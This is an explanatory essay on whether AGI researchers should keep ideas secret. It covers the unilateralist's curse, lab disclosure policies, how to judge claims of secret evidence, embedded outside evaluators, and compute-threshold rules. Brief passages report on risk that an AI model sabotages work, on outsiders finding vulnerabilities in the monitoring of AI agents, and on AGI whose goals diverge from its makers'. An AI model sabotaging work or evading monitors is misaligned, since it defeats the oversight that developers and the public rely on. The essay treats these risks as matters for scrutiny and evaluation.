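With 20 researchers, the chance that at least one mistakenly releases the idea is 88%. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased towards publishing, because the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. In a group of five, each researcher would have to cut their own chance of a mistake to about 2% to bring the group's risk back down to 10%.

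These figures hold only if the errors are independent. Five people who trained in the same laboratory would probably make many of the same mistakes, in which case the chance of publication would be between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the object is worth. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their estimate. A researcher can make a similar correction without talking to anyone, by asking how good the idea is likely to be if everyone else who had it decided to stay silent. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, but one of four people able to act should go ahead only if the net benefit seems at least one standard deviation above zero.

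Another remedy is for everyone to share their information and reasoning until they agree. But they may not know who else has had the idea, and their disagreement may be about whether to share it. People can also argue for a long time without agreeing, as happened in the forecasting studies.

The last remedy changes who decides without changing anyone's opinion. Bostrom and colleagues summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". People could follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or let the tallest person choose. The table gives simple calculations for some of these rules, assuming five people who each misjudge 10% of dangerous ideas and 10% of harmless ones.

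| Rule for publishing | Dangerous idea gets out | Harmless idea stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| The tallest person decides | 10% | 10% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the same curse in reverse. If anyone can veto publication, the most worried person decides for everyone, and the group withholds two-fifths of its harmless ideas. A majority vote does well at both publishing harmless ideas and withholding harmful ones, because it fails only when three people make the same mistake.

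Researchers can't vote on whether to publish a secret idea unless they know what it is. A researcher who can't safely tell the others could instead imagine the vote, and publish only if they think most of the others would agree. This is less reliable, but it at least makes unusually optimistic people pause if they know they are unusually optimistic. Researchers can also reach real agreements, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year settled on guidelines. The microbiologists could discuss the danger fairly openly because it came mostly from doing the experiments, but AI researchers would have a harder time if merely describing an experiment were dangerous.

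Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against their argument, since dissidents and mavericks have often done good by acting alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their whole position. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential to authority that they benefited from a push towards acting alone.

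That reply is fairly convincing for AI, where researchers usually gain jobs and status by publishing, so there is less excessive caution to offset. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower objection that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. This objection is compatible with the original argument, which already allows that sufficiently rational people could correct for the curse, and it leaves open how many AI researchers do.

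### How OpenAI, MIRI and Conjecture restricted their work

OpenAI tried a mild form of restraint in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2. It published a paper describing the model but released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full one. It said it was worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions over the following months, but in August two computer science graduates released their own copy. OpenAI had shared the idea, so anyone with enough money for computing could repeat the work without its data. It released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay still gave people some time to study the smaller versions, which was part of OpenAI's purpose.

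MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, had gone much further a few months earlier. In its *2018 Update*, Nate Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

Soares's main worry was that nobody could tell in advance where a basic insight about AI would lead. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating upper and lower bounds, which makes a result more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the calculation. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to the research that produced programs that can. If MIRI's discoveries were more like probability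 theory, they might help people build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe, and it could take years to find out which kind they were.

Soares also thought secrecy would help his researchers think. Some had avoided promising ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas would be safe to share. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats. Soares expected outsiders to get little from half-formed work, which took time to explain. He accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outsiders interested in the same problems.

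Soares recognized that the case for secrecy depended partly on the route to AGI. If existing deep learning methods were close to AGI, MIRI's theories would probably come too late to help anyone build it, and there would be less reason to hide them. But his colleagues disagreed about how close AGI was, so he didn't want a policy that would be safe only if it was near.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that the main secret project had "largely failed". The project was an attempt to find a new foundation for safe AI that didn't rely on the usual methods of machine learning. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

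Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saying that MIRI's move to secrecy would at least generate data about the consequences of secrecy. It has generated very little, because nobody ran the same project openly for comparison and, according to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some research areas or why it failed. Other researchers may therefore repeat its mistakes. But one commenter recalls that few outsiders checked MIRI's work when it was public. Those who did, including Paul Christiano, mostly said they couldn't see why the approach would succeed, which MIRI already knew. Secrecy may therefore have deprived MIRI of less useful criticism than it would most organizations.

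MIRI has since turned to persuading governments and the public. By the end of 2024, it thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI (MIRI, 2024). It can argue for this without revealing how to build AGI, because its case rests on people's poor understanding of how to control such a system. MIRI also planned to expand its research team, partly to communicate results better, but still expected to prioritize policy and public communication over research.

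Conjecture, a London startup working on AI safety, published its own disclosure policy in 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds AI openly, and had found it hard to contain a risky discovery there. Conjecture classifies each project as public, private (known only to named groups) or secret (known only to named individuals). It also decided not to release its models by default. The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people are able to publish a dangerous idea by mistake. The policy reduces that number, but it also reduces how many people could notice that the idea doesn't work.

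### Byrnes's appeal to Dileep George

Byrnes has instead asked researchers to make discoveries in a safer order. In 2024 he addressed a public appeal to Dileep George, who co-founded the AI companies Numenta and Vicarious and then moved to Google DeepMind. George compares language models to airships, which were far ahead of the first aeroplanes but soon fell behind. He and Byrnes both suspect that AGI will come from the learning algorithm of the human cortex.

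Byrnes asked George to put off working out the details of that algorithm until someone knows how to give such a system safe motives. He hoped George would work on the motives himself, and said he'd be happy for George to go back to the cortex afterwards. He doesn't expect solving one problem to solve the other. The brain's basic drives, such as hunger, pain and the wish for company, come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so even a complete account of the cortex would leave out most of what researchers need to know about motives. He cites highly capable sociopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring kindness.

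George suggested that people would notice problems and adapt as AI gradually developed. Byrnes doubts this because many obvious, serious problems have gone unsolved for decades. Even agreements that look successful can fail. For example, the Soviet Union ratified the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly kept its enormous programme.

George's restraint would achieve less if more people were looking for the same algorithm. Suppose each searcher has an independent 20% chance of finding it in the next few years. If George were one of two searchers, his stopping would cut the chance that somebody finds it from 36% to 20%. If he were one of ten, it would fall only from 89% to 87%. Byrnes's request therefore makes most sense if the route is as neglected as he believes.

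Byrnes largely avoided the usual dilemma because he was writing to someone who already shared his view, so he didn't have to give any new reason to think the algorithm exists. He would face the dilemma if he wrote to Sam Altman, because he would first have to convince Altman that language models are the wrong route, and a convincing case might lead OpenAI to look for the right one.

### The case for sharing

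In 2023 Christiano defended sharing information about what language models can and can't do, including models set up to act as agents. He accepted that this might attract more investment but thought it would still reduce risk. People can often follow an agent that works through a problem in written steps, so he considered progress on such agents safer than progress that depends on larger and less transparent models. If everyone held back, developers might later find a lot of unused ability in existing models and exploit it all at once. Governments and the public also can't prepare for abilities they don't know about.

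His argument covers test results and small improvements to agents, not every discovery about how to build AGI. It also works much better for language models than for Byrnes's algorithm, because researchers can measure what a language model does today and warn people about it, but they can't test an algorithm that hasn't been found. For someone in Byrnes's position, much of the useful evidence would also help show people how to build the algorithm.

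A second argument for openness is that somebody else will probably have the same idea. Nonlinear, an organization that helps start projects on long-term risks, collected summaries of writing on information hazards, and one of the main considerations in them is how few people know the information. If many others know it or soon will, controlling how people use it makes more sense than hiding it.

The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse supports this up to a point. If 20 people have an idea and each has a 10% chance of publishing, one person's silence makes a difference only when the other 19 also stay silent, which happens 14% of the time. But in those cases, 19 other people have judged the idea too dangerous to share. Someone who publishes because they think silence is pointless is ignoring the only situation in which their choice matters.

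The lead gained by keeping a method secret can be short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept its raw reasoning and most details of the training private. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published a description of how it had trained the model. R1 is weaker evidence for independent discovery than it looks, because OpenAI had already said that o1 used reinforcement learning, and the release showed that the approach worked. Others might have taken longer if OpenAI had kept the whole project secret.

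Secrecy also deprives a project of outside criticism. An essay summarized by Nonlinear argues that a closed project misses the experts who would have spotted its mistakes, and that its staff come to settle disputes by pleasing the right people. These harms build up slowly, while the gains from secrecy are obvious from the start, so organizations tend to stay secret for too long. Nonlinear's researcher objected that the essay gives no examples, and that private companies develop products in secret without collapsing. A colleague suggested that the need to make a profit forces companies to correct their mistakes. A secret theory about how to control AGI has no comparable check, since nobody can test it until AGI exists. Criticism is therefore probably worth more to safety researchers than to companies developing products.

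A researcher could choose something between publishing everything and telling nobody, such as showing an idea to one trusted critic or publishing the conclusion without the method. But one critic may miss a flaw that a thousand readers would find, and anyone who learns the idea might pass it on. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky imagined a company where 150 people know an important secret. If each had a 1% chance of letting it slip, there would be a 78% chance of it getting out. He wanted companies to let small groups work in isolation and still earn promotion for results they never published.

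### What companies and safety groups share now

The leading AI companies now publish a lot about what their models can do but much less about how they made them. This roughly matches the distinction Christiano drew, though it also suits their business. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, hardware and training method. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each reason mattered.

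Individual researchers also withhold ideas about how to build AGI. In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, what lets people learn from so few examples. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions but that researchers can no longer discuss every machine learning idea freely. He didn't say whether he was protecting the public or his company.

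How much safety groups publish depends on what they study. METR, which grew out of a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, publishes its measurements of AI agents. After MIRI published a book in 2025, an employee confirmed to a potential donor that the group had adopted its closed policy for fear of speeding up AI. But he said MIRI withholds full lists of its work and spending for a different reason. It wants the freedom to try unusual projects without having to justify each one, and it accepts that some donors will give elsewhere as a result.

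## How withheld evidence affects what others should believe

In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever wouldn't explain how a model might learn the way a teenager learns to drive. He did argue that some method must exist, because people learn this way. Anyone can check that argument, but it doesn't show that Sutskever knows what the method is.

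He may have a real insight that he is keeping from competitors, or he may have no answer that would hold up under questioning. The rest of the interview fits both readings. He said AI now had more companies than ideas, which would make a good idea worth guarding. But his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion while doing only research, and when Patel asked how it would make money, he said the answer would reveal itself. People invest in such a company largely because they believe its founder knows something others don't, so he had a reason to sound as if he did.

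Some researchers withhold an idea because they think it is dangerous, and to an outsider their silence looks just like commercial secrecy. The difference should show over time. Someone with a commercial secret can share it with investors under a confidentiality agreement, and with everyone once a patent protects it. Someone who fears that an idea is dangerous should keep it from investors above all, even at a financial cost, but might tell a safety researcher who couldn't profit from it. An outsider can't tell the two motives apart from a single refusal, and a founder with a commercial secret can always give safety as the reason because it sounds better.

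### How much to trust a secret argument

Two people who met the conditions of Aumann's theorem could keep their arguments secret and exchange only probabilities, because each could rely on the other's honesty. But someone who hears a real expert say "I have a strong argument but cannot share it" has to ask how often experts say this when they have no such argument.

Imagine 100 experts, 10 of whom have a sound argument for their route to AGI. Nine of those 10 say they have an argument they can't share, and so do 27 of the other 90. These are rates of 90% and 30%. Of the 36 experts who make the claim, nine have a sound argument, or one in four. The calculation in odds gives the same answer:

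$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A listener who started at 10% should therefore move to 25%. That justifies asking more questions, but the expert is still three times as likely to lack a sound argument as to have one. Few of the 27 need to be lying, because most people with a flawed argument think it is sound, and nobody can show them the flaw if they keep the argument secret.

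If making the claim brings investment or status, more experts will make it without a sound argument. The table keeps the 10% starting belief and the 90% rate for experts who have a sound argument.

| Experts without a sound argument who make the claim | Listener's belief after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, experts with and without a sound argument make the claim equally often, so the listener learns nothing from it. The claim can even be evidence that the expert lacks a sound argument. Suppose only 20% of experts with a sound argument make the claim, because the rest say nothing at all in case even a hint helps someone build AGI. If 30% of the other experts make it, the listener's probability that the expert has a sound argument should drop from 10% to about 7%.

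An expert's record also matters, but it affects the starting belief, not the strength of the claim. Sutskever helped build the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Someone who therefore gave him a 30% chance of having a sound argument before he spoke should raise that to 56% at the original rates. The $3 billion from his investors is weaker evidence than it seems, because although they may have heard the idea in confidence, they may also have been relying on the same record as everyone else.

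Claims of secret evidence from rival camps tend to cancel out. If an advocate of scaling and an advocate of world models both make such a claim, and both are equally likely to make it without having the evidence, a listener has no more reason than before to prefer either approach.

### What the public debate leaves out

Even if nobody bluffs, an audience can reach the wrong conclusion from true statements when the evidence is filtered, meaning that someone has chosen what to disclose.

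Suppose ten companies each test the same unfashionable route to AGI. Each company has a 40% chance of an encouraging result if the route works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Encouraging results are valuable and perhaps dangerous, so the companies keep them all secret. They publish half of the discouraging results, which are safe to share and of little use to rivals. Outsiders then see five discouraging results and hear nothing from the other five companies.

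An outsider who started out 50% confident that the route works and counted only the published failures would drop to 9%. But a company has a 70% chance of staying silent if the route works and a 52.5% chance if it doesn't, so each silence is some evidence that it works. Counting the five silent companies as well, the outsider should be at 30%. In practice nobody knows these percentages, so the outsider can't correct exactly for the unpublished results. They should still be less confident that the route has failed than they would be from the published results alone.

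Companies also filter in the opposite direction, publishing results that advertise their product without revealing how it works. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an unreleased model, each of which solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Ten successes in 12 attempts would suggest a much more capable model than ten in 1,000.

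Together, the two filters could make language models look more reliable than they are and the rival routes less promising than they are.

Insiders also argue from more recent evidence than outsiders. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, in a post that Willison quotes, wrote that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best systems can do "months before anyone else". An OpenAI employee who seems oddly sure of an approach may have seen an unpublished result, or may just be enthusiastic about the company's work. Brown added that the July 2025 mathematics olympiad result surprised even many OpenAI researchers, so a company's own staff may not fully know what its systems can do.

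### Sealed predictions and trusted reviewers

An expert who can't explain a prediction can still prove when they made it. They can write it in a private file and publish the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its text, which practically no other text would produce. When they later release the file, anyone can check that it matches the code. Sutskever could have used this method to record a forecast of how many hours of practice some future system would need to learn to drive, without revealing anything about how to build the system.

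Part of the benefit comes before anyone opens the file, because experts who know that others will check their predictions have less reason to bluff. This moves the listener towards the top row of the table. But an expert could cheat by sealing many predictions and opening only the successful ones. If 20 independent predictions each have a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Experts should therefore announce how many predictions they have sealed and when they will open them all. Even then, a sealed prediction doesn't help someone who has to decide before the opening date.

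Testers can also withhold a model's answers. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge made up of research problems their authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the attempts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. If OpenAI had described its results without publishing the proofs, outsiders could not have found that mistake.

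A trusted outsider who sees the secret evidence can help sooner. If a reviewer endorses 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, a listener who thinks an argument has a 25% chance of being sound should raise that to 57% after an endorsement. If the reviewer depends on the company for money or future access, and therefore endorses 60% of unsound arguments, the listener should raise it only to 31%.

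METR has done this kind of review for Anthropic, though on safety rather than routes to AGI. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the full version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR assessed whether the cuts in the public version were justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is more relevant to the dispute over routes, because Amodei expects models to speed up AI research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions for this review. METR reports that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR also tries to mark which of its own conclusions rely on such evidence.

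### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Another source told Reuters that the companies and evaluators would keep arguing because what a company considers valuable intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

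Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on October 15, are fairly generous. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators start with less generous terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

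OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. OpenAI will let them see source code, training data and saved versions of its models where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time (both statements are in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

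Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This is a useful safeguard because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see can allow for the missing evidence, as the outsider did with the five silent companies.

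Readers also need to know who has a stake in the result. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

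These arrangements will probably do little to settle the dispute over routes to AGI. The evaluators' job is to judge safety, and NDTV reports that METR has no access to model architecture, the system's internal design, at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a narrower limit, under which Anthropic can redact certain architectural details from METR's reports. Either way, METR may be unable to tell the public whether a model is still a scaled-up language model or contains something new, which is what LeCun and Marcus would most want to know.

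### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Someone can also prove that a method works without revealing it. In 1535 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest by solving 30 cubic equations set by a rival, and he kept his method secret. Nobody had to trust him, because anyone could check his answers by putting them back into the equations.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing math problems, but it didn't identify them. Mathematicians objected that they couldn't verify the claim. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that mathematicians can check, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is for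 computers to find even approximate answers.

Mathematicians could now check the proofs for mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that by the next day mathematicians or OpenAI had found a sign error in one proof, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results come with a formal version that a computer can check in Lean. Readers can accept those proofs with much less trust in OpenAI, though specialists still have to judge whether the results are new and important. The other 58% need careful human reading, which can take months or years for a major result.

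OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which answered the question Willison had raised in August. The 372 families are equivalent to about 9% of these. This is only a rough success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. This selection matters a great deal for estimating how often the model succeeds, but it doesn't make any single proof less valid.

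Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The exceptions included a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, whose write-up people edited for readability. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI provided estimates of the computing power and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name.

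The manuscripts are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's system can do, but much weaker evidence of how it was built. If the system is a language model with more training, its proofs are strong evidence against the view that language models could never do original mathematics. If OpenAI has added a component that handles explicit symbols, Marcus could argue that the proofs partly support his view.

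The same problem arose after the olympiad result in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that Marcus asked how the model's architecture differed from earlier ones and what data it had trained on, and that OpenAI didn't answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the model "a next-word prediction machine" in a post that Willison quotes. His description is relevant to the dispute over routes to AGI, but outsiders couldn't check it.

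A demonstration could do more to support Sutskever's case than to settle what is inside OpenAI's model. If his company built a system that learned to drive in ten hours, it would show that he had found something, even if nobody else knew how it worked. He seems to agree, since he told Patel that seeing an AI do something is incomparably more convincing than reading an essay about it, and that his company has enough computing power to convince anyone its approach is correct. Until the company gives such a demonstration, others can judge his claim only by his record and what he says.

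### Kokotajlo's case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would do the most damage once a company had built AGI. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system that the people in charge believe is safe but whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

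A small group of reviewers is more likely than a large one to miss a flaw in a safety argument. If each reviewer had an independent 1% chance of noticing the flaw, 30 reviewers would all miss it 74% of the time, but 300 would all miss it only 5% of the time. Kokotajlo expects openness to bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The benefit would be smaller if the reviewers thought alike, and insiders know the system better. Outsiders also have to be interested enough to look, and few checked MIRI's work when it was public.

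Experience with AI companies partly supports him. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Since one or two outsiders could find new weaknesses in three weeks, insiders had probably not caught everything that mattered.

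Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous because it would make companies race harder. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also argues that foreign governments will find out what the companies are doing through spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did. He therefore wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models and their arguments for why those models are safe. He also wants them to let at least 10,000 outside researchers test any model they use internally. The companies would still keep the trained parameters secret so that terrorists couldn't run the model.

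This argument is weakest in assuming that announcements no longer help competitors. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that a company already working as hard as it can may still benefit from learning which approach to pursue. But Kokotajlo's proposals would have developers disclose what a system can do and why they think it is safe, not how they built it. Rivals would learn much less from this than from the full method, and outside critics would still have most of what they need to find a mistake in the safety argument.

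## Making policy when experts disagree about the route

Kokotajlo's proposals, like several laws and proposed laws, assume that whoever builds AGI will be a company large enough for a government to find and question. That is reasonable if AGI needs data centres costing billions of dollars, but some routes might not require them.

### Rules that assume large-scale training

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their safety tests of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump later revoked it.

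Experts also disagree about compute thresholds. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes three camps. Some researchers support the thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. Regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a weak indicator of danger. How people use a model after its release is a better indicator, though harder to measure.

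Steven Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI could learn from scratch on one gaming graphics card, and he expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. If he is right, a compute threshold would fail to cover such a system. A good gaming card does something like $10^{14}$ operations a second, so one card would take about 3,000 years to reach the EU's threshold.

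One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, roughly 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. The reader admitted that comparing connections to bytes is very rough. But if the comparison is right, and the project needs 3,000 cards for the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects training to take, it would use about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, still only 4% of the EU's threshold. Byrnes could therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands and the project would still fall below the threshold. It is more doubtful whether the algorithm he has in mind exists at all.

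The AI Act lets the European Commission designate smaller models as risky, but the Commission would have to know about them. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and organizations could use it. He thinks getting from the first clearly relevant result to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as estimating millions of person-years for the same progress. He therefore thinks that knowing where the big data centres are would be only slightly useful to governments.

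Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a milder version of this argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only the most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold.

### When a compute rule is the better choice

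Suppose a government can afford only one of two rules. A compute rule, which applies to very large training runs, cuts the expected harm from AGI by 60% if AGI needs such runs and by nothing if it doesn't. A route-neutral rule, such as compulsory testing of any highly capable system, cuts the harm by 35% either way. These numbers are purely illustrative. If $q$ is the probability that AGI needs large-scale training, the compute rule is better when

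$$0.6\,q > 0.35, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 58\%$$

Two experts' disagreement about $q$ therefore affects which rule they choose only when their estimates are on opposite sides of 58%. Experts at 65% and 95% would both choose the compute rule, and experts at 10% and 50% would both choose the neutral one.

Experts also usually argue about a different probability from the one that matters here. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, but he could still expect a world model to need an enormous training run on video. If so, he and Amodei would both put $q$ well above 58%. The AAAI survey asked whether scaling current approaches would yield AGI, so a government can't infer $q$ from the 76% who were sceptical.

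The 58% depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Compute rule is better if $q$ is above |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| AGI would do twice as much harm if it didn't need large-scale training | 74% |
| The compute rule raises harm by 10% if AGI doesn't need large-scale training | 64% |
| The neutral rule cuts harm by only 10% if AGI doesn't need large-scale training | 29% |

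Byrnes would accept the second row's assumption or something stronger, since he thinks brain-like AGI would be much harder to control than a language model. The third row reflects a worry from one of his readers that limits on computing power would push companies to look for more efficient methods and so bring AGI closer.

The last row matters most because it gives a reason to doubt that the neutral rule is neutral. Byrnes thinks a new kind of system might become superintelligent while its developers were still experimenting with it, in which case a rule that applied at release would come too late. Testing earlier might not be enough either, because a system that keeps learning could lack a dangerous ability when tested and acquire it days later.

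A government that can afford both rules doesn't have to choose. If the rules work independently, together they cut the harm by 74% when AGI needs large-scale training ($1 - 0.4 \times 0.65$) and by 35% when it doesn't. Adding the compute rule therefore cuts the expected harm by a further 39 percentage points times $q$. Even someone who put $q$ at 20% would expect it to cut the harm by about 8 more percentage points, which might well justify a cheap reporting requirement.

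### Delay, convenient experts and false balance

Sarma and colleagues argue that waiting for experts to agree before making policy won't work for AGI, because the disagreement may last until events settle it. In the extreme case, experts would agree on the route only after somebody had built AGI. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and his co-authors call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early but may act too late if they wait.

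The best-documented examples of such delay come from other fields. In the 1980s the Reagan administration answered calls to cut the pollution that causes acid rain by asking for more research, and Congress didn't require large cuts until 1990. AI seems to have no equally clear case. Experts did disagree about SB 1047, and Newsom's veto of the bill put off regulation for a year, but he had other reasons for rejecting it, and industry had lobbied hard against it.

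Waiting isn't always a mistake, because delaying a measure does harm only if the measure would have been a good one. Sarma and colleagues point out that early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

When experts disagree, officials can also pick the ones who suit them. Suppose five of 20 leading experts hold a certain view. If three of the 20 were drawn at random for a panel, all three would hold that view less than 1% of the time. An official who chooses the panel can always get that result, and the public would then see three leading experts agree.

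California may be an example. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that Fei-Fei Li would help lead a group advising the state on AI rules. Li had publicly opposed the bill, while Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had supported it. This doesn't show that Newsom chose her for her opinion, and the group still recommended more disclosure by developers and more outside assessment. SB 53 drew on its work.

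The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the United Nations, has a procedure that makes this kind of selection harder. As Bommasani explains, governments and organizations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses among them based on expertise and a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. A panel on AGI could also balance experts who favor different routes, though somebody would still have to decide how many seats each route should get.

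A third problem is advice that misrepresents how opinion is divided. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although most climate scientists thought human activity was contributing substantially. False consensus can mislead people too. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any rapid increases in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists didn't understand them well enough to estimate them. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but anyone who remembered only the range would have underestimated the risk.

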